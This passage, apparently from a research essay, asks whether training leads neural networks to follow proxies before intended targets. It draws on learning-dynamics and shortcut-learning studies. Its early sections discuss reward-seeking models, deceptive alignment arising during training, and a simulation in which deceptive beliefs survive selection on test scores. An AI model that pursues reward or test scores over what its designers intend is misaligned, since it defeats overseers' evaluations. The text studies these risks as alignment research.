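Language models may be such systems. Pretraining exposes a model to a great deal of text about honesty, harm, instructions and what people want. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to behave as an assistant. If the target of fine-tuning is to follow instructions within ethical limits, the model may already represent everything it needs, and fine-tuning would only have to connect those representations to its behaviour.

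Some researchers use this to argue that the target would come before proxies rather than after them. A pretrained model would understand the target before it had any strong goals, so training would not need to build a separate proxy goal. Where a proxy and the target led to different rewards, gradient descent would favour the target.

The earlier example of two parameters that need each other suggests how much difference this could make. Starting from 0.001, the pair took until time 5.8 to reach 10 percent of its final strength. If one parameter, the concept, is already at full strength and stays there, the other, the link, can grow immediately and reaches 10 percent at about time 0.1.

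But pretraining also strengthens the concepts of proxies. Pretraining text covers flattery, popularity, examinations and how people try to impress a judge, as well as honesty. In the two-feature example, tripling both scales makes learning nine times faster and leaves the order unchanged. Pretraining would cause the target to be learned first only if it increased the target's availability relative to the proxies'.

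The reward itself is an especially awkward proxy. A reward-seeking system aims for a high score, which matches what its designers intended only while the scoring is accurate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that signs of motivations like reward-seeking are starting to appear, and argues that several related motivations are at least comparably plausible. A model that understands what its designers want may also understand how they will score it. If the scoring sometimes departs from what they want, the model's concept of the scoring will predict reward better than its concept of their intention.

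*How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes another way the concept of the target could take over. A system starts with proxies, but its world model gradually develops a more accurate account of what training rewards. Gradient descent can then improve performance by building a circuit that uses this account to select actions. That circuit gains influence step by step as the proxies lose it.

Even then, the system needs a way to pick out the right part of its world model. The talk compares this to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. This simple rule usually works, but a duckling that hatches in front of a person follows the person instead. An AI system might similarly learn to do whatever a certain person says, or whatever a certain computer records. These are also proxies, although much better ones than running to the corner.

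The pretraining argument is therefore a strong reply to the claim that targets must come late because the system lacks a concept of them. It does not settle which of the available concepts training connects to behaviour first. It is also of little help where suitable pretraining data is scarce, as may be the case for robots.

### Is training more like selective breeding?

Another reply is that selective breeding is the right comparison, not natural selection. Dog breeders choose which animals reproduce and in what conditions they live, just as AI developers choose the training data and what to reward. Dogs bred as companions are usually friendly, and many breeds hardly ever attack a person without provocation. If breeders could achieve this with random mutations, gradient descent might do better, because it adjusts every parameter using purpose-built examples.

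The comparison is fair in one important respect, which is that breeders and developers can both correct for a proxy they suspect, while natural selection cannot. A breeder who notices that a dog is obedient only when it smells food can test it without food and breed from a different dog. Developers can add training examples in which the proxy and the target diverge.

In the two-feature example, such additions shorten the proxy-seeking phase more easily than they eliminate it. Lowering the proxy's accuracy from 90 percent to 60 percent cuts the phase from 18 units of time to about 2. With the target's scale at 0.3, the proxy's accuracy would have to fall below about 55 percent for the target to lead from the start, which is close to the 50 percent at which the proxy would be useless for predicting the label.

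They also have to know which proxy to look for. The mazes Langosco and colleagues used were as artificial as a kennel, and the mouse still learned to run to the corner. A breeder who judges dogs only at shows will get dogs that behave well at shows, but not necessarily elsewhere. The friendliness of modern dogs is evidence of where thousands of years of breeding ended, not of which traits appeared first.

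### Two related evolutionary models

The closest published argument comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the success of each depends on what others are doing. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) treats each training example as a player. The player's strategy is the direction in which it pushes the parameters, and its payoff is higher when the batch's average push reduces the loss on that example. The mathematical analysis uses half the mean squared error as the loss and considers two features: a core feature, which always agrees with the label, and a shortcut, which is easy to learn but misleading.

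They prove that training first acquires the features that explain more of the variance, which can give shortcuts an early advantage. This agrees with the two-feature example, where a larger scale makes a feature vary more. They illustrate the result with a network trained on coloured images of handwritten digits. The network learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later.

In Li and colleagues' model, the long-run result depends on the training method. Gradient descent that uses every example at each step ends up mainly improving the part of the network that handles the shortcut, while training on small random batches mainly improves the part that handles the core feature. If this holds generally, the noise in ordinary training should help the network learn the target. But Li and colleagues assume that a separate subnetwork for each feature already exists, and the argument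 that proxies come first is partly about how such subnetworks form.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) presents a second model, in which selection acts on a population of whole AI systems. Each system holds a fixed number of beliefs. Every belief has an alignment signal, which is how much it helps the system on a test, and a true value, which is how good its effects are in the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its value negative, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Systems with higher test scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation.

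In the simplest version, the share of deceptive beliefs depends strongly on the correlation between signal and value. When the correlation is zero, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start and about 35 percent are, on average, after selection. When it is perfect, none are deceptive at either point. Test scores were almost the same throughout, at about 0.39 to 0.43, so a good score did not show whether the population had kept useful beliefs or harmful ones.

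Eicher then drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 percent of the beliefs, about 32 percent were deceptive at the end. Part of this increase may come from how deceptive beliefs were counted, because a belief from the neutral cluster can also happen to have a positive signal and a negative value.

Adding mutation, which replaced some inherited beliefs with others, let selection raise the test scores much further. Under the strongest selection, the average score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. The true value went from −0.058 under weak selection to −0.083 under strong selection, so it did not improve with the scores.

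Each remedy Eicher tried worked poorly on its own. Making the test better at detecting true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points but lowered the scores. Updating the questions to catch common deceptive beliefs reduced the true value. Combining the two with mutation raised the true value and cut the deceptive share by about 9 points, with no significant change in scores.

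Eicher's model supports the general point that selection on an imperfect measure can preserve whatever scores well on it, but it doesn't test which solution comes first. In the simulation, selection acts on finished models over many generations, not on changes inside one network during training. Deceptive beliefs are also no easier to acquire than benign ones with the same signal, whereas the argument that proxies come first relies on proxies being easier to acquire than targets.

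### The prediction and what would refute it

With these qualifications, the argument predicts that a system will go through a proxy-seeking phase before it becomes target-seeking if

- the proxy agrees with the target in most of the training data,
- the proxy is available enough, compared with the target, to make up for being less accurate, and
- the system has no ready-made link from a concept of the target to its behaviour.

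Gradient descent may begin to learn the proxy and the target at the same moment, so "before" means that the proxy is the first to control behaviour when the two disagree. The theory predicts only this order. The target may take over later, but not if the proxy never fails in training or training stops too early.

To test the prediction, researchers must name the proxy in advance, test the network throughout training, and measure availability separately, for example by timing how fast the network learns each feature alone. If they infer that a feature was more available because the network learned it first, no result could contradict the prediction.

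The prediction would be wrong if networks regularly followed the target first even though a separate measurement showed that the proxy was much more available and nearly as accurate. It would also be in doubt if making the target easier to extract did not lead networks to follow it sooner. If proxies came first even when they were both harder to extract and less accurate than the target, they would do so for a reason the argument leaves out.

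Researchers could use a different experiment to test whether adaptive walk theory adds anything to the explanation. They could give a network two features to learn, where the one that brings the larger improvement has a very shallow slope at the start. Selection should take the larger improvement first, while gradient descent should start with the smaller one. If the network learned the smaller improvement first, that would support the claim that steep slopes determine the order, and count against applying the odds from biology to neural networks.

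## In what order do neural networks learn features?

Neural networks often learn features one after another, even though gradient descent updates every parameter at once. A feature here is any pattern in the data that helps predict the answer. For one simple kind of network, a formula gives the order exactly.

### An order that mathematics can predict

A deep linear network passes its input through two or more layers that only multiply and add. The extra layers don't let it compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but they change how it learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the relationship between inputs and outputs into separate patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two correlate in the training data. If u is the amount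 of a pattern that a two-layer network has learned so far, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the earlier example of two parameters that need each other, with u as their product. The product follows an S-curve, which reaches half its final height at time

t = (1/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting value. With u₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 gets there at about time 1.0 and a pattern of strength 1 at about time 3.5.

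The network learns both patterns from the start, but it appears to learn them one after the other. By time 1.3 it has learned 90 percent of the stronger pattern and only about 1 percent of the weaker one. It doesn't reach 10 percent of the weaker pattern until about time 2.4. The loss drops by about 8 as the network learns the stronger pattern, then by less than 0.2 between times 1.3 and 2.4.

Starting values hardly affect the order when strengths differ this much. The stronger pattern would have to start below about 4 × 10⁻¹² to be learned second. But with strengths of 1.1 and 1, the stronger pattern would lose its lead if it started at about half the value of the other.

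The formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the starting weights keep the patterns from interfering with each other. Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks that started from small random weights and learned 32 items arranged in a branching tree of categories. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both a linear and a nonlinear network, although the researchers expect the match for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

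If inputs differ in scale, how fast a network starts to learn a feature depends on the feature's scale multiplied by its correlation with the answer. In the earlier two-feature example, that product is 0.8 for the proxy and 0.3 for the target, so a two-layer network would also learn the proxy first. If the scales were equal, it would learn the target first because the target is more accurate.

### Plateaus and sudden gains

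Researchers call this stop-and-go pattern saddle-to-saddle learning. A saddle is a point where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss still falls in some directions, like the highest point of a mountain pass. Training slows near a saddle, gradually moves away from it, and then speeds up until it approaches the next one. A graph of the loss over time therefore shows long plateaus broken by sudden drops.

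Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why the early solutions are simple, meaning that they need few units. A unit might be a neuron, a filter that scans an image, or an attention head, which lets a language model combine information from different words. They prove that for any solution where training a small network could come to rest, a larger network of the same design has points where the slope of the loss is zero and the network computes the same function. These points are usually saddles. During a plateau, the larger network therefore behaves like a smaller one, and each sudden gain brings one or a few more units into use.

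Networks can learn one unit at a time for two reasons. In linear networks, patterns grow at different speeds because some are stronger in the data. In a simplified attention model, units grow at different speeds because they start at different sizes, and larger units grow faster, which widens the gap. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², where v is a unit's size. If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the first grows without limit as time approaches 500, when the second has reached only 0.002.

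Zhang and colleagues tested the consequences of this difference. Adding units shortened the plateaus in the attention model but had little effect on those in the linear network. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but the attention model kept its plateaus. Larger starting weights also shortened the plateaus.

Their analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks, and they don't expect every kind of network to train this way. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deeper networks leave the first saddle. In the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so it is at least twice as large in layer 16. This is a fairly weak bias towards simple solutions at the first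 step.

### Plateaus and adaptive steps compared

Saddle-to-saddle learning is the closest thing in neural networks to an adaptive walk. In both, long waits alternate with rapid change, and larger improvements tend to arrive sooner. The average wait for a mutation that will fix is inversely proportional to its selection coefficient, and the time a deep linear network takes to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's strength.

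A network on a plateau is already building its next feature even though its loss is flat, whereas a population waiting for a mutation makes no progress towards it. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually develop "quiet" internal features before they suddenly master a whole task.

Chance affects the order of learning much less in a deep linear network than in an adaptive walk, where a smaller improvement often fixes before a larger one. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the random choice of training examples could change this order. In a six-layer network, this randomness delayed the learning of five patterns, but the network still learned them from strongest to weakest. A deep linear network that starts from small weights therefore resembles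 a greedy walk more than natural selection.

Unlike a rugged fitness landscape, the loss landscape of a deep linear network has no poor local optima, so the order in which the network learns patterns doesn't affect where it finishes. Deep linear networks therefore can't be used to test whether learning a proxy early would prevent a network that does have poor local optima from learning the target.

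### Features that need several inputs at once

Some features are useless until a network has found several inputs that matter together. Suppose there are d inputs, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of four of them, z₁z₂z₃z₄. None of the four correlates with the answer on its own, and neither does any pair or group of three. Now suppose the answer is

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

Here z₁ is useful by itself. Once the network has learned it, finding z₂ is easy, and so on up the staircase.

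*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures this difficulty with a number called the leap. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one term introduces when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 4 for the product alone and 1 for the staircase.

They conjecture that training takes about d^(L−1) steps for a function with d inputs and leap L, or about d steps if L is 1. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, a function with 100 inputs would take roughly 100 steps to learn if its leap is 1 or 2, a million if its leap is 4, and 100 million if its leap is 5. They prove a version of the conjecture for certain functions in two-layer networks, with a training procedure modified to train the layers separately.

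They also trained a network of 300 neurons with 100 inputs on the sum of z₁ and the products of the first five, nine and 14 inputs. These four terms introduce one, four, four and five new inputs. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each of the larger products.

A useful intermediate step makes a solution easier to reach, as with double mutations in biology. Adding the term z₁z₂ to the product of four inputs reduces the leap from 4 to 2, which cuts the expected training time from the order of a million steps to the order of 100.

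The leap result supports the claim that a target takes longer to learn when it depends on several inputs and none of them is useful alone. A proxy that depends on one input could be learned first even if it is much less accurate. But learning the proxy could also help the network learn the target sooner. If z₁ is a proxy for the whole staircase, learning it is the first step towards learning the rest. In the earlier two-feature example, the target did not build on the proxy, so learning the proxy only delayed learning the target.

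### A race between dormant neurons

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, give a more general account of which feature a network learns next. They divide a two-layer network's neurons into active ones, which already affect the output, and dormant ones, which are still close to zero. Each dormant neuron grows at a rate that depends on how well its output matches the remaining error, and the first to grow large enough becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and the process repeats with the neurons that are still dormant.

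They applied this to addition on a clock face with 20 positions. The network received each number as a pattern made of three waves. Each wave had a coefficient that measures its size, which was 10 for the slowest wave, 5 for the next and 2.5 for the fastest. The network learned the waves in that order, as the theory predicted. According to the theory, size determines the order, so the network would have learned the fastest wave first if it had been the largest.

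For one special type of linear network, they prove that their account matches gradient descent as the starting weights shrink towards zero. For the other networks, the evidence comes mainly from simulations.

### Early experiments on simplicity

Well before these newer theories appeared, researchers were testing whether networks learn simple things first. Rahaman and co-authors (2019) found that networks fit the slow variations in a function (its low frequencies) before the rapid ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. In the same year, Nakkiran and co-authors found that networks first learn nearly linear functions.

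In 2023, Refinetti and co-authors studied which statistics networks use to tell classes apart. According to *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that a science of AI must study training, the networks first used differences between the averages of the classes, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later relationships among three or more inputs. For example, a network sorting photographs might first use the average brightness of each part of the picture, and later which parts tend to be bright together.

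*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), by Belrose and co-authors, extended this work to real data. For language models, they compared the models' predictions with those of a simple rule based on word counts. The difference shrank early in training as the models came to resemble the rule, then grew as they moved beyond it.

The paper also describes a simplicity bias that does not depend on learning order. If researchers set a network's parameters at random and keep only the networks that fit the training data, some solutions appear far more often than others, and ordinary training tends to find those same solutions. A simple final solution is therefore weak evidence that the network learned simple things first.

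### Language models during training

Newer studies test language models at many points during training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the probability each model gave a word with estimates based on counts in the model's training text. The simplest estimate uses only how common the word is, and the others use how often it follows the previous one, two, three or four words.

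In every kind of model tested, the match between the model's predictions and single-word frequency peaked first, followed by the match with word pairs and then longer sequences. The match with the simpler counts then declined, especially in larger models. The order was the same in three quite different network designs, whose predictions had a correlation of at least 0.93 with one another from step 80 onwards.

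The same order appears for individual facts. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses counts from the training text to predict how a model's preference for the right answer will develop. In the two smallest models, the prediction depended less on single-word counts and more on counts of longer sequences as training continued. By the end, counts of three-word sequences had 2.7 to 4.9 times the weight of single-word counts.

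In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training on 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They tracked how well the model predicted each token in a set of test texts from the words before it. The prediction error on a typical token stayed level, fell over a fairly short period and then levelled off again. The model learned common tokens earlier than rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words earlier than those that required a long passage. On average, it learned to predict books, papers and general web text first, mathematics later, and reasoning and computer code last.

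These studies measure how well models predict text. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested abilities instead, using 53 simple tasks and 38 tasks that combine them. One simple task is to turn "run" into "running", and a combined task also puts the result in capital letters. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

Models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, learned tasks in a similar order. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, and learned multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning late. The correlations fell substantially when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score, so the agreement depends on what counts as having learned a task.

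In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one part, and in three they learned it before both. The saved versions were about 20 billion tokens apart, so some tasks that seem to have been learned at the same time may have been learned one after the other. These results support the idea that abilities with many components take longer to learn, though a model may not divide a task into the parts the task's designers had in mind.

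### What counts as simple

"Simple" means something different in almost every one of these results:

| Result | What networks learn first |
|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | Patterns that correlate strongly with the output |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solutions that need few units |
| Abbe and colleagues | Terms that introduce few new inputs |
| Kunin and colleagues, clock addition | Waves with large coefficients |
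| Rahaman and co-authors | Low frequencies |
| Nakkiran and co-authors | Nearly linear functions |
| Refinetti and co-authors | Averages, then relationships between pairs of inputs |
| Michaelov and colleagues | Word frequencies, then longer sequences |
| Liu and colleagues | Usually the parts of a task before the whole |

These orders can conflict. If a fast wave has a large coefficient and a slow wave has a small one, we would expect a network to learn the slow wave first based on spectral bias, but in clock addition Kunin and colleagues predict that it learns the fast one first. Similarly, if a product of four inputs explains most of the answer and a single input explains very little, the network would learn the product first under a rule based on strength. Under the leap result, it would learn the single input first if there are enough irrelevant inputs to search through.

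Frequency could explain many of the results without any preference for simplicity. Common words and short phrases are simple, but a model also sees them more often. *Position* raises the possibility that networks merely favour frequent patterns, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in nature or in the data people collect. The results in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) fit this explanation. Early in training, the loss fell for common and rare material alike, then it fell fastest for common material, and rarer material improved later.

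Wang and colleagues partly separated the two explanations by training a small model on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, with each length equally common. The model still learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. This suggests that complexity affects the order, but there are far fewer possible short expressions, so each one probably appeared more often in training.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes other explanations for the order, including that some skills are prerequisites for others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that the strongest evidence about the effects of training data would come from controlled changes to the data. Researchers rarely make such changes at realistic scale because of the cost.

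A proxy may need fewer inputs than the target but occur less often in the training data, or the reverse. So calling the proxy "simpler" doesn't predict that a network will learn it first unless we also specify which kind of simplicity controls the learning order in that network.

### Do the gains shrink?

In Fisher's model, successive adaptive steps get shorter on average, each by nearly the same fraction. Gains during training can also shrink, but for a different reason. A deep linear network learns the strongest pattern first, and learning a pattern of strength s lowers the loss by s²/2. The patterns of strength 4 and 1 therefore lower it by 8 and then by 0.5. How quickly the gains shrink depends on the pattern strengths in the data.

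According to the formula that Kunin and colleagues derive, the clock-addition network's three waves lower the loss by 5, 1.25 and about 0.31. Each reduction is a quarter of the one before only because each wave had half the coefficient of the previous wave. With coefficients of 10, 9 and 8, the reductions would be 5, 4.05 and 3.2.

In other cases the gains need not shrink. The four terms that Abbe and colleagues used had equal weight and were uncorrelated, so each accounted for a quarter of the initial error. Later terms took longer to learn, but learning them reduced the error by just as much. If the product of five inputs had twice the weight of z₁, learning it would reduce the error by four times as much, yet the leap result implies that the network would still learn z₁ first if there were enough inputs.

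Wang and colleagues measured how much the loss on individual tokens fell in real language models. Across seven kinds of text, the typical fall ranged from 3 percent below the overall figure to 5 percent above it. Code, which the model learned latest on average, had the largest typical fall. The total loss fell more slowly later in training mainly because the model was learning fewer tokens at a time, while the loss on each one still fell by about the same amount.

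Features differ in how many tokens they affect, however. One rule of grammar might improve predictions for thousands of tokens, while a rare fact improves only a few. The gain from each new feature could therefore shrink even if the gain per token does not. To test this, researchers would have to identify the features and measure how much each one reduces total loss. Even a steady decline in these gains would be weak evidence for adaptive walk theory, because they would also shrink if networks simply learned the strongest or most common features first.

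## Do networks learn shortcuts before the intended rule?

Networks learn a shortcut before the intended feature when the shortcut is easier to extract by enough to outweigh its lower accuracy. When the intended feature is easier, they usually end up relying on it. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in training but fails when conditions change, so relying on one is a simple case of proxy-seeking. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe many failures of deep learning as symptoms of shortcut learning, and note related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics.

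### How researchers build a shortcut into the data

Most experiments pair the feature that the network is meant to use with a second one that usually agrees with it. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, coloured pictures of handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit in 99 percent of the training images. When tested on images in which colour and digit were unrelated, the network named 50 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 96 percent for a network trained without that link.

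They also tracked the training loss separately for images that fitted the colour rule and for the exceptions. The loss on the fitting images soon fell almost to zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it began to fall. This rise is direct evidence that the network used the shortcut first. A network that is following colour will confidently misread a 3 painted in the colour of the 7s, whereas one that was merely slow to learn the exceptions would not get worse at them.

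In the training data of *Learning from Failure*, only the digit predicted the label every time, so the data somewhat favoured the digit over colour. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls this design one of the most canonical. In other experiments the shortcut always works in training, as going to the corner did in the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, so nothing in the data favours the intended feature.

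### Decodable or used

In this research, the feature a network "learned first" can mean the first to become decodable or the first to be used. A feature is decodable if a simple classifier can read it from the network's internal activity, and it is used if the network's answers depend on it. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) measured decodability by freezing an image network and training a single linear layer to classify an object's colour, shape or texture from the activity in one of the network's upper layers.

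A feature can be decodable long before a network uses it. In a network with random parameters, a linear layer could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer, and shape and texture well above chance. Counting every decodable feature as learned would mean that this network had learned colour before training. Proxy-seeking is defined by behaviour, so what matters here is the order in which a network starts using features.

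In untrained networks, colour was the easiest feature to decode, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images where two of these features both predicted the label perfectly, and the feature that was easier to decode before training was also easier to decode afterwards. The less decodable feature sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

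*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained three quite different network designs on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks relied on the cues in a consistent order. For photographs of faces, they generally relied on ethnicity most, then gender, then age.

### Cases where the intended feature is easier

A shortcut does not always do harm. Nam and colleagues reversed the task on their coloured digit images, so that the network had to name the colour and the digit was the shortcut. The network named 99.97 percent of the colours correctly when the digit no longer helped. The loss curves for images that fit the shortcut and for the exceptions were almost indistinguishable, so there was no sign of an early phase in which the network followed the digit.

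They concluded that colour is easier to learn than digits, but they inferred this from the result itself.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, measured ease separately. They used prediction depth, which is the number of layers a network needs before its answer for an image stops changing. They get the answer at each layer by comparing the network's activity for that image with its activity for labelled training images. The average depth was 2.2 for handwritten digits, 3.9 for pictures of clothing and 6.8 for photographs of vehicles.

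They then placed two pictures one above the other. The lower one was the intended feature, and the upper one was a shortcut that always agreed with it in training. To test the network, they blanked out the upper picture.

| Study | Intended feature | Shortcut | Chance | Accuracy when the shortcut no longer helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Digit | Colour | 10% | 50% |
| Nam and colleagues | Colour | Digit | 10% | 99.97% |
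| Nam and colleagues | Object in a photograph | Type of image corruption | 10% | 23% |
| Nam and colleagues | Type of image corruption | Object in a photograph | 10% | 98% |
| Murali and colleagues | Clothing | Digit | 50% | 51% |
| Murali and colleagues | Clothing | Vehicle | 50% | 99% |

With clothing as the intended feature, the network performed at chance when the shortcut was easier and almost perfectly when it was harder. In both cases, the training data never penalised it for using the shortcut. A network doesn't always rely entirely on an easier shortcut, though. When a small white patch with a depth of only 1.1 was the shortcut for digits, accuracy without the patch averaged 69 percent and varied widely over four runs.

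How easily a network learns a shortcut also depends on its architecture. Murali and colleagues put a white patch in the left corner of images of even digits and the right corner of images of odd ones. A network sensitive to location learned to use the patch. Another network cut each image into pieces and ignored where each piece came from, so the patch's position neither helped nor harmed it.

### When a less accurate shortcut wins

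In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces are needed in the boundary that separates the two classes. Their simplest feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separates them. More complex features arrange the classes in alternating slabs, which need four cut-offs for five slabs and six for seven.

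Researchers trained networks on one simple feature and 249 complex "five-slab" features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To test which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which removes its connection with the label. Shuffling all 249 complex features made no difference to how well the network separated the classes, while shuffling the simple one left it no better than guessing. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100 percent accuracy, so they were able to learn from the complex features.

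The result held even when the simple feature was less accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict at most 95 percent of the labels, and combined it with seven-slab features that were always right. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95 percent on new data. They scored between 98 and 99.9 percent on the training data, which is more than the noisy feature allows, probably because they memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the better rule.

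Hermann and Lampinen tested how accurate an easy feature must be before a network relies on it more than on a harder, more accurate one. The hard feature was right 90 percent of the time, but the network had to compute it as an XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature. When the easy feature was no better than chance, the network used the hard one. By the time the easy feature was right 80 percent of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one.

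Their decoders could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless, but could read the hard one reliably only when the network was using it. So finding an easy shortcut inside a network is weak evidence that the network uses it.

### Measuring accuracy and ease separately

Adding slabs and using XOR both make a feature more complicated. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied a feature's availability, meaning how easy it is for a network to use, without necessarily changing the rule. They generated data from two hidden numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut. A feature's predictivity is the probability that the sign of its number matches the label. They changed availability by scaling the feature or by passing it through random layers that a network must in effect undo.

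Two correlated features can both be informative, so even an ideal classifier may use the shortcut a little. Hermann and colleagues calculated how much an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut and subtracted that from the network's reliance. The difference is the shortcut bias, which ranges from −1 to 1.

When two features were each right 90 percent of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, they relied mainly on the shortcut even when it was less accurate. This bias grew with the number of layers and was very small in linear networks.

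That last result is about networks that have finished training. A linear network with no shortcut bias at the end may still have relied on a shortcut earlier in training, as the one in the two-feature example did.

For very wide two-layer networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

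a × μ,

where a is the feature's scale and μ is how far its average lies from zero in each class, measured in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85 percent of the time has a μ of 1.04. By this rule, the less accurate feature wins once its scale is about 24 percent larger.

Availability also matters in images. When the shortcut was a coloured circle and the intended feature was a coloured square, enlarging the circle made an image network rely on it more. In photographs of birds, where the background was the shortcut, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved the network's accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background. These results support a causal role for availability, but the experiments did not track which feature the network learned first.

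### How fast each feature grows

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tracked both the intended feature and the shortcut throughout training. In one experiment, the intended answer was the product of ten inputs, each +1 or −1, and the shortcut was the product of four others, which agreed with the answer 90 percent of the time. At regular points, they measured how closely the network's output matched each feature and how well they could decode each feature by retraining only the last layer. The network first followed the shortcut almost completely and learned the intended product later.

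They also calculated how strongly the first update favours the inputs that belong to each feature. Let p be the share of training examples in which the shortcut is right, n the total number of inputs, and s and c the numbers of inputs in the shortcut and the intended feature. Ignoring constants, the shortcut's signal divided by the intended feature's signal is

(2p − 1) × n^((c − s)/2).

The first factor is the shortcut's correlation with the answer, and the second is how much easier the shortcut is to learn than the intended feature. If both features need the same number of inputs and the shortcut is right 90 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.8, so the intended feature starts faster. If the shortcut is just as accurate but needs two of 100 inputs where the intended feature needs four, the ratio is 80. The shortcut would then start faster even if it were right only 51 percent of the time.

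Once the network has learned the shortcut, gradient starvation slows its learning of the intended feature. Qiu and colleagues find that the gradient towards the intended feature shrinks to 4p(1 − p) times what it would be without the correlation, which is 36 percent for p = 0.9 and 4 percent for p = 0.99. Their networks still learned the intended feature eventually, even at p = 0.99.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a related result for a two-layer network without simplifying the network or its training. The intended rule is an XOR of two inputs, and the shortcut is a single input. Both features grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut's head start is larger by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' ratio for features that differ by one input. As the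 shortcut grows, it increasingly suppresses the XOR feature.

If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network is still wrong on almost all of them at the point where it would have learned the XOR on its own. With more exceptions, the XOR can catch up. In a simplified version with one neuron, the XOR grows at the rate

2p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p))

after the shortcut has levelled off. If it starts from 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of time for p = 0.9, 84 for p = 0.99 and 570 for p = 0.999.

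Networks don't always learn the two features in separate phases. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions like those of Abbe and colleagues. The intended staircase had 14 steps and the shortcut had seven, yet the network learned parts of both at the same time. This makes sense because the first step of the intended staircase is as easy to learn as the first step of the shortcut.

This overlap matters for several methods of removing shortcuts, which stop a network early and assume that the examples it gets wrong are the exceptions. These methods identified the exceptions well when the features were products. On staircases and a harder set of images, the correctly picked examples stayed below half of the picked examples and real exceptions combined.

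### What pretraining changes

A pretrained network already has many features when it is first trained on data that contains a shortcut. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested how this affects which rule the network learns, using versions of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. The researchers fine-tuned each version on tasks that could be solved with either a surface rule, such as whether a certain word appears, or a linguistic rule that depends on grammar.

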